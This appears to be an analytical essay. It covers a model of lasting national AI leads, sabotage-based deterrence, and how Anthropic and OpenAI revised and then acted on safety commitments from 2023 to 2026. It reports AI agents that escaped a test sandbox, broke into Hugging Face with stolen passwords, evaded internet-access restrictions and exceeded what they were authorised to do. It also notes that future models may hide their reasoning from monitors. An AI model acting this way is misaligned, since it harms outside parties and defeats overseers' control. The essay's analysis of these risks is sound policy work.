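Here c and d are the rates at which the follower catches up in technology and deployment. The number p measures how much a country learns from using AI widely, and q measures how much better AI encourages wider use. Both gaps close if c + d is greater than zero and

c·d > p·q

Suppose c and d are both 0.14, so either gap would halve in five years by itself. If p and q are both 0.1, the gaps shrink by about 4 percent a year. If p and q are both 0.2, the gaps grow by about 6 percent a year. The follower copies at the same rate in both cases, but in the second the leader learns faster than the follower can copy.

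The model has four cases, depending on whether hardware is scarce and how quickly investment responds to higher productivity:

| | Hardware is plentiful | Hardware limits deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment responds quickly** | The condition above decides, and the income gap follows at once | The leader's extra income buys hardware, which allows more deployment |
| **Investment responds slowly** | The same condition decides, but the income gap opens later | Hardware and other capital build up together over years |

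Scarce hardware might seem to help the follower by holding the leader back. It can do the opposite if the leader spends its higher income on more hardware. Let e be the rate at which the follower catches up in hardware, and m the strength of this reinvestment. With fast investment, the main condition for the gap to close becomes

c·(e − m) > p·m

If c is 0.14, e is 0.2 and m is 0.05, the gap closes as long as p is below 0.42. If the leader reinvests twice as heavily, p has to be below 0.14. Sytsma's highest value for m, 0.1, represents a wartime-scale mobilisation that puts about 10 percent of GDP into AI hardware each year.

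The model assumes that AI reliably does what its operators intend, so no country loses control of it. It also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour. In an appendix that relaxes the second assumption, a decisive advantage could still occur. But if AI and people are as hard to substitute for each other as Jones and Tonetti's weak links, with an elasticity of 0.3, the appendix's formula puts a ceiling on effective labour, however many AI agents a country deploys. Deploying more agents would then not be enough to keep widening the income gap, although better technology still could.

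### How often the simulated leader stays ahead

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly drawn values. The leader began with an advantage in technology, deployment and hardware that lasted between 3 and 24 months and then faded. He counted how often the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year to reach that ratio.

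| Length of head start | Lead fades | Lead grows but stays below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

The percentages are averages over runs with fast and slow investment. A longer head start makes the final gap larger but hardly changes whether the lead lasts, which depends on the feedback.

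The ranges Sytsma chose explain much of this result. He drew c evenly from −0.5 to 0.3. A negative c means that the technology gap reinforces itself, as it might if the leader's AI were improving itself faster than others could copy it. Five eighths of the range is negative, and in those runs the lead cannot fade under the model's equations. In the remaining runs, where technology tends to spread, the lead faded more than half the time.

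Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold lead, 1,942, or 96 percent, had a self-reinforcing technology gap. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and feedback between technology and deployment drove only 2. About three quarters of the runs with a self-reinforcing technology gap reached a hundredfold lead, compared with only about one in twenty of the other runs. Those with the self-reinforcing gap took ten years on average to reach that lead, and the others that reached it generally took longer.

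Sytsma says the results are not forecasts. His model shows well that a lead can last without an intelligence explosion, but the headline figure of about 50 percent mostly reflects how often he allowed the technology gap to reinforce itself.

### How little a late response achieves

A second experiment tests what happens if the follower acts once the leader's income is five times its own. In the stronger of two policy packages, the follower tries to slow the leader's research, restrict its hardware and reduce what it learns from deployment. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that this package prevents within twenty years.

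| | Weak version | Medium version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology gap feeds itself | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Other causes | 30% | 68% | 93% |

A package that only limits where the leader can sell and deploy its AI does much worse. Its strong version prevents less than 1 percent of the cases where technological progress reinforces itself, and 19 percent of the others. Acting earlier helps most when progress reinforces itself. In those cases, the strong version of the other package prevents about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if the follower starts early, roughly twice as many as if it waits until the gap is fivefold.

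Sytsma infers that timing can matter more than force. The direction of this result is convincing, because a small gap is easier to close than one that has been growing for years, but the effect sizes are less convincing. The strong package raises c by only 0.06, while c can be as low as −0.5 in the self-reinforcing runs. A rise of 0.06 would make c positive for only about one in eight values in that range, which is about how often the package works. A follower able to do more damage would succeed more often. The figures for other causes come from only about 80 runs.

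The model also includes little detail on how a follower could carry out such a policy. Export controls and limits on chip supplies work best for a country that already controls the technology. A follower without that control has fewer peaceful ways to slow the leader down, which makes sabotage more tempting.

### What past technological leads suggest

Most past leads ended. Britain tried to keep its industrial lead by banning the export of much of its textile machinery until the 1840s, yet the United States and Germany industrialised and overtook it. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted from 1945 to 1949. Japan and South Korea closed most of the income gap with the United States within two or three generations.

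But catching up isn't automatic. China's income per person is still well under half of the American level, and India's is much lower. Britain's industrial lead also lasted long enough for it to conquer an empire, so even a temporary lead can have permanent effects on other countries.

All of Sytsma's historical evidence suggests that followers catch up. Research loses about 15 percent of its value each year as others copy or surpass it, and smartphones went from 10 to 50 percent of users in four years. His case for a self-reinforcing technology gap depends on a calculation about the future. He assumes that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of the gain would matter to the wider economy, and that a quarter of that would remain as a lead after others copied the rest. These assumptions give the limit of 0.5. If only a tenth remained, the limit would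 be about 0.2.

No past technology did the research needed to improve itself, so the fact that followers caught up in the past doesn't rule out a permanent lead in AI. It does put the burden of proof on those who expect one. In known cases, secrecy delayed followers by years or decades, and leads lasted longest where followers lacked the skills, capital or political freedom to copy the leader.

### Why a leader would restrict and a follower would hurry

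Whether a leading country gains by restricting its technology depends on whether it cares more about its own output or its lead over others. If the earlier economies of 60 and 40 trade and share technology so freely that they grow as one economy of 100, Davidson's equation gives a combined output of 1,000 after 18 years, with 600 for the larger country and 400 for the smaller. If they separate at the start, the larger has only 130 after 18 years and the smaller 63. Separation would raise the ratio of their outputs from 1.5 to 2.1, but leave the leader with about a fifth of the output it would have had by sharing.

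A government that cared only about its citizens' incomes would share its AI technology. A government that feared its rival might keep the technology to itself, since the rival's income would also pay for weapons. Accelerating growth makes sharing more profitable but also makes it more dangerous to fall behind. So growth by itself doesn't force governments into hostility, but it makes existing hostility much more damaging.

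The follower has a simpler reason to hurry. If the gap is going to widen, each year of waiting leaves the follower weaker compared with the leader. But a lead that will grow can look the same at first as one that will fade, so a follower that waits for proof may act too late, while one that acts early might attack a rival whose lead would have disappeared anyway.

### Why the two sides might fail to make a deal

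War destroys things that both sides value, so in principle both should always prefer some peaceful deal. Political scientists explain some wars by a *commitment problem*, in which a state growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep the deal later.

Suppose two states have to divide something worth 100. Each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined output, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. With economies of 60 and 40, the larger state can expect 50 from a war and the smaller 30. Both would then prefer any peaceful division that gives the smaller state between 30 and 50.

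Suppose the ratio is about to rise to 6. The larger state would then win 86 percent of the time and could expect 76 from a war, so it would leave the smaller state no more than 24. The larger state might promise today to leave 30, but once it was stronger it would gain by breaking the promise. The smaller state therefore does better by fighting now, even though the war destroys 20 of the 100.

This happens only because the shift in power, about 26 points, is greater than the combined cost of the war to both sides. If a war cost each side more than 13 points, the smaller state would do better to wait. James Fearon, who helped develop the theory of commitment problems, gives the cost of war as one reason he doubts that AI will upset the balance between nuclear powers, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

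Fearon argues that even a much richer state could not safely invade a rival able to destroy some of its cities. The richer state would first have to find and destroy nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons in a single attack that it could not test in advance. The rival could guard against such an attack by using decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or even smuggling weapons into the attacker's cities. The American economy is already more than ten times the size of Russia's, yet the United States still cannot dictate terms to Russia. If Fearon is right, an economic lead would bring wealth and influence but not control over a nuclear-armed rival, and that rival would have much less reason to risk a war.

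Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, points out that a government could still attack because it feared a disarming first strike, even if such a strike was technically impossible. In *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), Jack Clark concludes from RAND research on this danger that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could itself make war more likely. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AI may strengthen the pressure for preventive action, but may also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger that is still unclear.

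The history of the nuclear age is somewhat reassuring. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States carried out neither attack, although its leaders had good reason to expect both rivals to become more dangerous.

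### Deterrence by sabotage

Sabotage is far less destructive than war, so nuclear deterrence does less to prevent it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose making the threat of sabotage a source of stability. Under *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that helped prevent war between the superpowers.

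A rival would begin with spying and then move to hidden sabotage. For example, an insider might tamper with training data, or hackers might quietly degrade a training run so the finished model performs badly. If that failed, the rival could openly attack a data centre's cooling system or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre or threaten other targets. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that no state can reliably protect itself. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, the whole project could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it.

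Hendrycks and his co-authors consider this standoff over sabotage the default, because it needs no treaty, only states that understand how vulnerable they are. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats the threat of sabotage as a possible default, and notes that a state could fear a rival losing control of AI as much as it fears the rival succeeding. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend clear rules about which actions would bring which response, openness about data centres, and building them far from cities.

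The proposal could let both sides go more slowly, because neither could expect to gain from a sudden dash for superintelligence if each believed the threat. But the comparison with nuclear weapons has an important weakness. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas nobody has defined how much AI progress amounts to a bid for dominance. A training run for a better coding assistant might look much like a training run for a weapon. States could disagree about whether anyone had made such a bid, and the leader would have good reason to hide its most advanced work.

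Sabotage also works better against a short lead that depends on one project than against a lead spread across an economy. A follower six months behind in AI could catch up by stopping the leader's main project for six months. In the example of the two economies, the follower is 16.7 years behind, and no attack on a single project would close that gap. If a lead comes from thousands of factories and data centres that pay for one another, as in Sytsma's reinvestment case, a follower would have to attack much of the leader's economy, which would be close to war. A follower that understood this would be more tempted to act early, while there was still a single project to stop.

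*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other to control AI. It recommends restraint on both sides, efforts to reassure rivals, and resilience. Restraint faces the same commitment problem as any other promise unless each side can check what the other is doing. Resilience is easier for a country to achieve alone. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prepare to withstand whatever advanced AI brings, including a rival's AI-enabled weapons, rather than concentrate on winning the race or slowing it. A country confident that its nuclear forces, power grid and government could survive a rival's lead would have less reason to attack before the lead grew.

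## Anthropic and OpenAI: safety commitments under commercial pressure, 2023–2026

In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI each published conditions under which they would slow down, when neither had a model close to meeting them. Both companies have since become far richer, and their models far more dangerous. Both weakened their promises as the stakes grew, as the race models predict if competition reduces safety. But in 2026 each also stopped or delayed work on its best models without waiting for the other to do the same.

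Dario Amodei oversaw research at OpenAI until he left with six colleagues and started Anthropic in 2021. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, they wanted a different approach to developing safer AI.

### The promises of 2023

OpenAI promised in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) to become more cautious as its systems got closer to AGI. "We are going to operate as if these risks are existential," the company wrote. It also argued that releasing a series of gradually stronger models would best help people and governments adapt. On this view, early release was a safety measure, so OpenAI did not yet have to choose between safety and sales.

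Anthropic made a more specific promise in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used safety levels modeled on those in biology laboratories, where more dangerous germs require stricter precautions. Each level of dangerous capability required a matching set of safeguards. If a model reached the next level before that level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training more powerful models. The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen these restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

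OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. Staff would score each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI would release a model only if its score, with safeguards in place, was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that score was high or lower.

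These promises barely constrained the companies at first, because they would slow a company down only once a model crossed a threshold. The companies also wrote the rules, judged their own compliance and could change the text. Making such a promise is therefore weak evidence of restraint. How a company acts when keeping the promise would slow it down is much better evidence.

OpenAI's staff soon had a dispute over day-to-day costs. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on the long-term control of advanced AI, resigned in May 2024. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes him as writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, replied that they were willing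 to delay releases for safety work. Leike had an obvious grievance, but his complaint fits the theory closely, since a safety team can lose the competition for chips without anyone breaking a published rule.

### How the promises came to depend on rivals

Anthropic made the first important change in October 2024. In a footnote to a revised policy, it allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small.

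OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, saying it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the dangers had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

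Both clauses are based on the assumption that once one dangerous system is available, another adds little risk. This is plausible for misuse, since a criminal who can already get help with a biological weapon from one company's unprotected model gains little from a second. It is much less plausible for loss of control. If two systems each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent, nearly double the risk from one system. An honest assessment under OpenAI's conditions should therefore rule out any loosening for loss-of-control risks.

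The largest change came in February 2026 with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy (Semafor, 2026, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would be unable to do useful safety research. In place of the pledge, the company would publish safety plans and regular reports on its models' risks.

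The reason is serious, because in Gan's model of three racing companies, even an extreme slowdown by one achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. But the condition removes the pledge when a race is close, which is when companies take the most risk in models of such races. The pledge would also seldom apply, because by Epoch AI's count the leading AI model typically stayed on top for about seven weeks, and few people would call that a significant lead.

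Revising a safety commitment does not always weaken it. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared such commitments to an early version of a product, which a company releases, learns from and improves. He warned that waiting for mature standards could take decades. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company.) His argument explains why the policies changed, but not why the most important changes all weakened them. A company that was only learning from experience would presumably also find some places where its promise to stop had been too weak.

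Altman has given another reason for moving on from the old policies. Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) reports his view that they were good for their time but focused on the release of finished models, while the danger now arises during training. He said OpenAI now writes an explicit argument for the safety of each large training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for success. This may well be an improvement, but he describes the old policies unfairly. Anthropic's 2023 policy was mainly a promise about when to stop training, and OpenAI's framework barred further work on a model whose risk remained critical.

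### The money at stake

At the start of 2025, Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $1 billion and OpenAI's was $5.5 billion, according to Weber and Renbarger (2025), *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap*. By July, Anthropic's was nearly $4.5 billion, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*.

Anthropic's growth then sped up. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* gives figures from the prospectus Anthropic published on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. In the second quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and an operating profit of $974 million, its first in the six quarters shown. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but about $72 billion of that was an accounting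 charge, recorded because investors held notes that could convert into shares and the shares had risen in value.

Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion (an annual rate of about $67 billion), after growing about 145 percent in the second. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz links the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several versions of Claude Opus and to OpenAI's impressive GPT-6 Astra. He also mentions seasonal effects and customers' worries about how Anthropic keeps their data. Astra can explain only a little of the slowdown, since OpenAI began to release it in September, the quarter's last month. But Anthropic has reason to fear losing customers to a better model. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, and that many large clients had no long-term contract.

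A six-week delay to new models might leave Anthropic's revenue about $2.4 billion a quarter lower than it would otherwise have been, for as long as the growth lasted. This rough estimate assumes that revenue keeps growing by $5.2 billion each quarter, as it did between the second and third quarters, and that all the growth depends on new models. The estimate is high, because existing models also win new customers. The sum is large for almost any company, but Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

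The companies have also promised to spend heavily on computing. In November 2025 Altman said that OpenAI expected to end the year with annualized revenue above $20 billion and had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Those commitments average $175 billion a year, almost nine times the revenue. Axios reported in September 2026, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's recurring revenue had reached nearly $70 billion a year, which would cover about 40 percent of the average. To meet its commitments, OpenAI therefore needs either much more revenue or funding from investors who expect its revenue to grow.

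Estimates of Anthropic's spending commitments vary with what they include. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, put its cloud computing agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. The contracts named in Kahawatungu's summary add up to about $637 billion, and Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's agreements with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Those payments would take 55 percent of Anthropic's revenue if revenue stayed at its third-quarter level.

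Fixed bills like these make any loss of revenue more dangerous, but they do not make every pause in training expensive. A company that postpones a training run can use the same chips to serve customers or do safety research, and if customers are waiting for capacity, it may earn more for a few weeks. The larger cost comes later, when the new model is released after a rival's.

### What Anthropic told its investors

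In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to "close the loop", so that its models do more and more of the work of building better ones. In a document written for investors, the company warned that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this, which is the incentive that models of automated research predict. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic will give outside evaluators access unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

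However, companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus so that shareholders cannot later sue them for hiding one. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic's prospectus has about 94 pages of risk factors, including AI models that act harmfully on their own and damages too large to insure. Lawyers would want the warnings about catastrophe and about losing to rivals in the text whatever the managers believed. The description of the business plan is more informative, because the company had no legal need to make self-improvement so central.

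Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, the initial public offering raised $81 billion and was the largest on record.

Anthropic's new shareholders have little formal power to demand speed or resist a delay. A single share held by the seven founders carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board. But the founders still need money for chips, and they need Anthropic's shares to be valuable enough to attract staff. OpenAI remained private, and Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing its work on safety and on cooperation with governments, according to the Brazilian report *Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic sobre riscos* (2026).

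### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. During a test of their hacking skills, the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems using stolen passwords and a previously unknown flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

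OpenAI then slowed down several times. It paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it stopped training and testing its most capable models to work on safety and security, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. At the end of that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Brockman said the company paused 25 percent of its production engineering projects during one security effort, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

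These decisions are the strongest evidence against the view that commercial pressure simply eroded safety commitments. OpenAI gave up weeks of work on its best models while competing closely with Anthropic, and no rival had agreed to do the same. But OpenAI also bore part of the risk itself, since few businesses would pay for a model that could ignore its limits and attack their systems. Shelving such a model may protect sales as well as the public, broadly in line with Tsoy's model of product safety.

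OpenAI also kept releasing powerful systems. On 1 September it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing the model, but restricted the most dangerous abilities to a small group of testers. The 2023 framework would have allowed this only if the safeguards had reduced the risk to medium.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei set out his case in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face suggested what a more capable group of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also blamed "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" for making the risks worse.

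He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom argues for a late pause on similar grounds.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. Then companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman promised the same access at OpenAI and argued that companies could start building trust without waiting for an exemption from competition law.

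Fudenberg and Koh also suggest evaluators of this kind, but the companies have only partly kept their commitment so far. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes the commitment but concludes that evaluators have not received the full access an employee has, because the companies also want to protect trade secrets. Still, one evaluation in November was useful. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

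Anthropic kept competing, launching Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay. The launch was consistent with the essay, in which he asked for slower progress across the industry and explicitly did not propose to stop training. It also shows that his call alone required little of Anthropic.

### Two announcements on one day

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security and monitoring. The company had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems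 in its own systems.

Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's contest, giving both rivals a six-week head start would lower a company's chance of winning from 33 to about 31 percent. Even with a six-week stop, a company that develops twice as fast as a year ago would make nearly 1.8 times the previous year's progress. The 100 employees are about 2 percent of a staff of 5,300. Amodei also said that smaller-scale work would continue and recover part of the lost time, according to *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* in the Russian magazine Профиль.

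Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors. As with a month of testing, the company loses more progress the more useful the model is. The wait loses about three days of progress at the old speed if the model would make research 20 percent faster, and 28 days if it would triple the speed. Amodei described a longer wait of 60 to 90 days as a promising idea for regulation. If the model would triple the speed, a 90-day wait would lose half a year of progress at the old speed. Such a rule becomes more restrictive as self-improvement gets stronger, which is desirable in a safety rule but would make a company reluctant to adopt the longer wait alone.

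Altman and Brockman published their own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future by building it. They proposed evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, and wanted developers to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new capability threshold. They announced no new delay. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared measures of progress in an essay eight days earlier.

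OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model assigns probability p to the piece that actually comes next, its perplexity is

exp(average of −ln p)

A model that always gives the right piece of text a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight equally likely pieces. Better models have lower perplexity. Calculating it takes little compute, and the result is hard to dispute once everyone uses the same text. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a limit based on perplexity alone would miss some of the most important progress. OpenAI therefore wants to combine it with other tests.

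For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman want developers to show that they can still monitor what a model is doing. Researchers now read the reasoning that models write out while solving a problem, but Brockman has warned that future models may do more of their thinking without writing it down.

OpenAI also published its own commercially sensitive record of perplexity over time. In the terms of Fudenberg and Koh's September model, this makes a secret lead a little harder to build. In the statement, OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards, and that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". This complaint, like the support for Amodei's call in September, is consistent with both a coordination problem and a prisoner's dilemma.

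### Promises and conduct moved in opposite directions

| Date | Promise or decision | Does it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic will pause if safeguards fall behind | Only in an extreme emergency |
| December 2023 | OpenAI will stop developing a model whose risk remains critical | No |
| October 2024 | Anthropic may lower safeguards if another developer is careless | Yes |
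| April 2025 | OpenAI may do the same, under conditions | Yes |
| February 2026 | Anthropic will pause only with a significant lead | Yes |
| August and September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training and shelves a model | No |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays training by at least six weeks | No |

From 2024 to early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made their written safety commitments increasingly dependent on what rivals did. In the second half of 2026, they did more than those commitments seemed to require. The theory that commercial pressure steadily reduces safety explains the earlier changes well but the later conduct poorly.

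Commercial pressure was evident in December 2025, when OpenAI declared a "code red" after Google released Gemini 3, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Takes Subtle Shots at OpenAI, Google* (2025). Amodei said that Anthropic had felt no need for one because it sold mostly to businesses. In January 2026, Quartz reports, he called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap". In February, Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, citing competition as the reason. However, the text of a policy would be the same whether managers changed it because they feared losing money or because they honestly thought a lone pause would be useless.

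The November delay is also less of an exception than it appears. Mowshowitz considered Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available, and Anthropic had just raised $81 billion. A company that is ahead and rich can absorb a six-week delay, and version 3.0 of the policy still allowed for restraint in that position. OpenAI's pauses are harder to explain this way, because they came when Anthropic was about to retake the lead.

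### Incidents, staff and reputation

OpenAI's decisions closely followed its incidents, which suggests that visible failures changed its managers' view of the danger. This fits one explanation from Gan's model, that companies may have raced because they believed the risk was low. The resulting caution may not last, because the memory of an incident fades while a stronger model brings in income every month.

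Anthropic's delay had no such trigger, so reputation may matter more in that case. Amodei describes how it could work through hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The resignations of safety researchers from both companies in 2026 put similar pressure on them from inside. People who can train frontier models are scarce, and when one leaves for a rival, the developer loses their skills and the rival gains them.

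Amodei also writes that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but adds that at other times it does not.

Share prices are weak evidence of how much caution costs. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent, to $106.45, on the day of the announcement, so investors clearly did not treat it as a disaster. But the price had already climbed 24 percent since 25 November, after a steep fall, and in a market this volatile it is hard to attribute one day's rise to a single piece of news.

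Google and Meta offer a partial comparison. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, but only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. Meta reported in August that its Muse model had hacked another company, also during a security test. If incidents alone made developers cautious, one would expect all four to have slowed down about equally. Differences between them would suggest that the size of the incident, press attention or managers' beliefs also mattered.

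### The charge of self-interest

Critics suspect that the companies want rules that protect them from competition. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", where regulatory capture means an industry shaping regulation for its own benefit. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, doubts the charge and believes that Clark and Amodei sincerely hold their views. He also reports that Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, replied that sincerity makes matters worse, because others can feel justified in building AI if a company that believes in the danger builds it anyway.

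The suspicion grew with the public offering. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning and was preparing to tell investors about a market worth $30 trillion. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto Romero found that readings of the September essay ranged from a marketing trick before the offering to a proposal far too weak for the danger.

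Amodei did not start calling for regulation because of the public offering, though that position may have become more profitable for him over time. He argued for regulation before the US Senate in July 2023, when Anthropic was a small company with little to protect. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written in June 2026 before the attack on Hugging Face, he was already complaining that governments moved too slowly for AI.

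Self-interest would not show that the rules were bad, either. In Gan's model even selfish companies gain from a binding limit on speed, so they should ask for one. What matters to everyone else is whether the rule reduces danger or merely keeps out competitors, and that depends on its design:

- Expensive testing favours large companies. A requirement that costs $200 million a year would take 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, but 40 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million.
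- A limit on capability restricts the leader first. If the leader has to wait six months at a threshold, a follower six months behind catches up.
- A limit on the rate of progress can preserve the existing order, because nobody may move fast enough to overtake.

The companies have asked for a mix of rules that would restrain them and rules that could burden smaller competitors. OpenAI's capability thresholds would restrict the leading developers most. Amodei's five principles for legislation are risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement and control over the pace of frontier development. The tests could burden newcomers if the law applied them to small developers. But Amodei also opposes weakening companies' liability for harm and wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Neither position would make sense for a company that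 only wanted protection from competitors, since a rich company has more to lose in court than a poor one.

### What would tell the explanations apart

The first good test of whether Anthropic's caution has returned comes in January 2027. If a rival releases a much stronger model before then, commercial pressure should make Anthropic start training on schedule regardless of the state of its safety work. A cautious company would instead extend the delay if its safeguards were not ready. Outsiders can judge this only if Anthropic states in advance what "ready" means and lets an evaluator check whether its safeguards qualify, because otherwise the company can always declare them ready.

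Internal records would reveal more than further essays. The share of computing power and senior staff devoted to safety should rise after incidents and stay high if managers are responding to danger, but fall again once the press loses interest if they are responding to publicity. The minutes of the meetings that approved the changes of April 2025 and February 2026 would show whether people discussed lost revenue, the futility of stopping while competitors continued, or both.

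The best test of whether AI companies support regulation out of self-interest would be how they respond to a rule that would cost them money without hurting smaller competitors. One such rule would require only the few most advanced developers to wait 90 days before using new models for research. It would be hard to accuse a company of protecting its position if it lobbied for this rule while it was ahead, but supporting the rule in public and then seeking exemptions would confirm the critics' suspicion.

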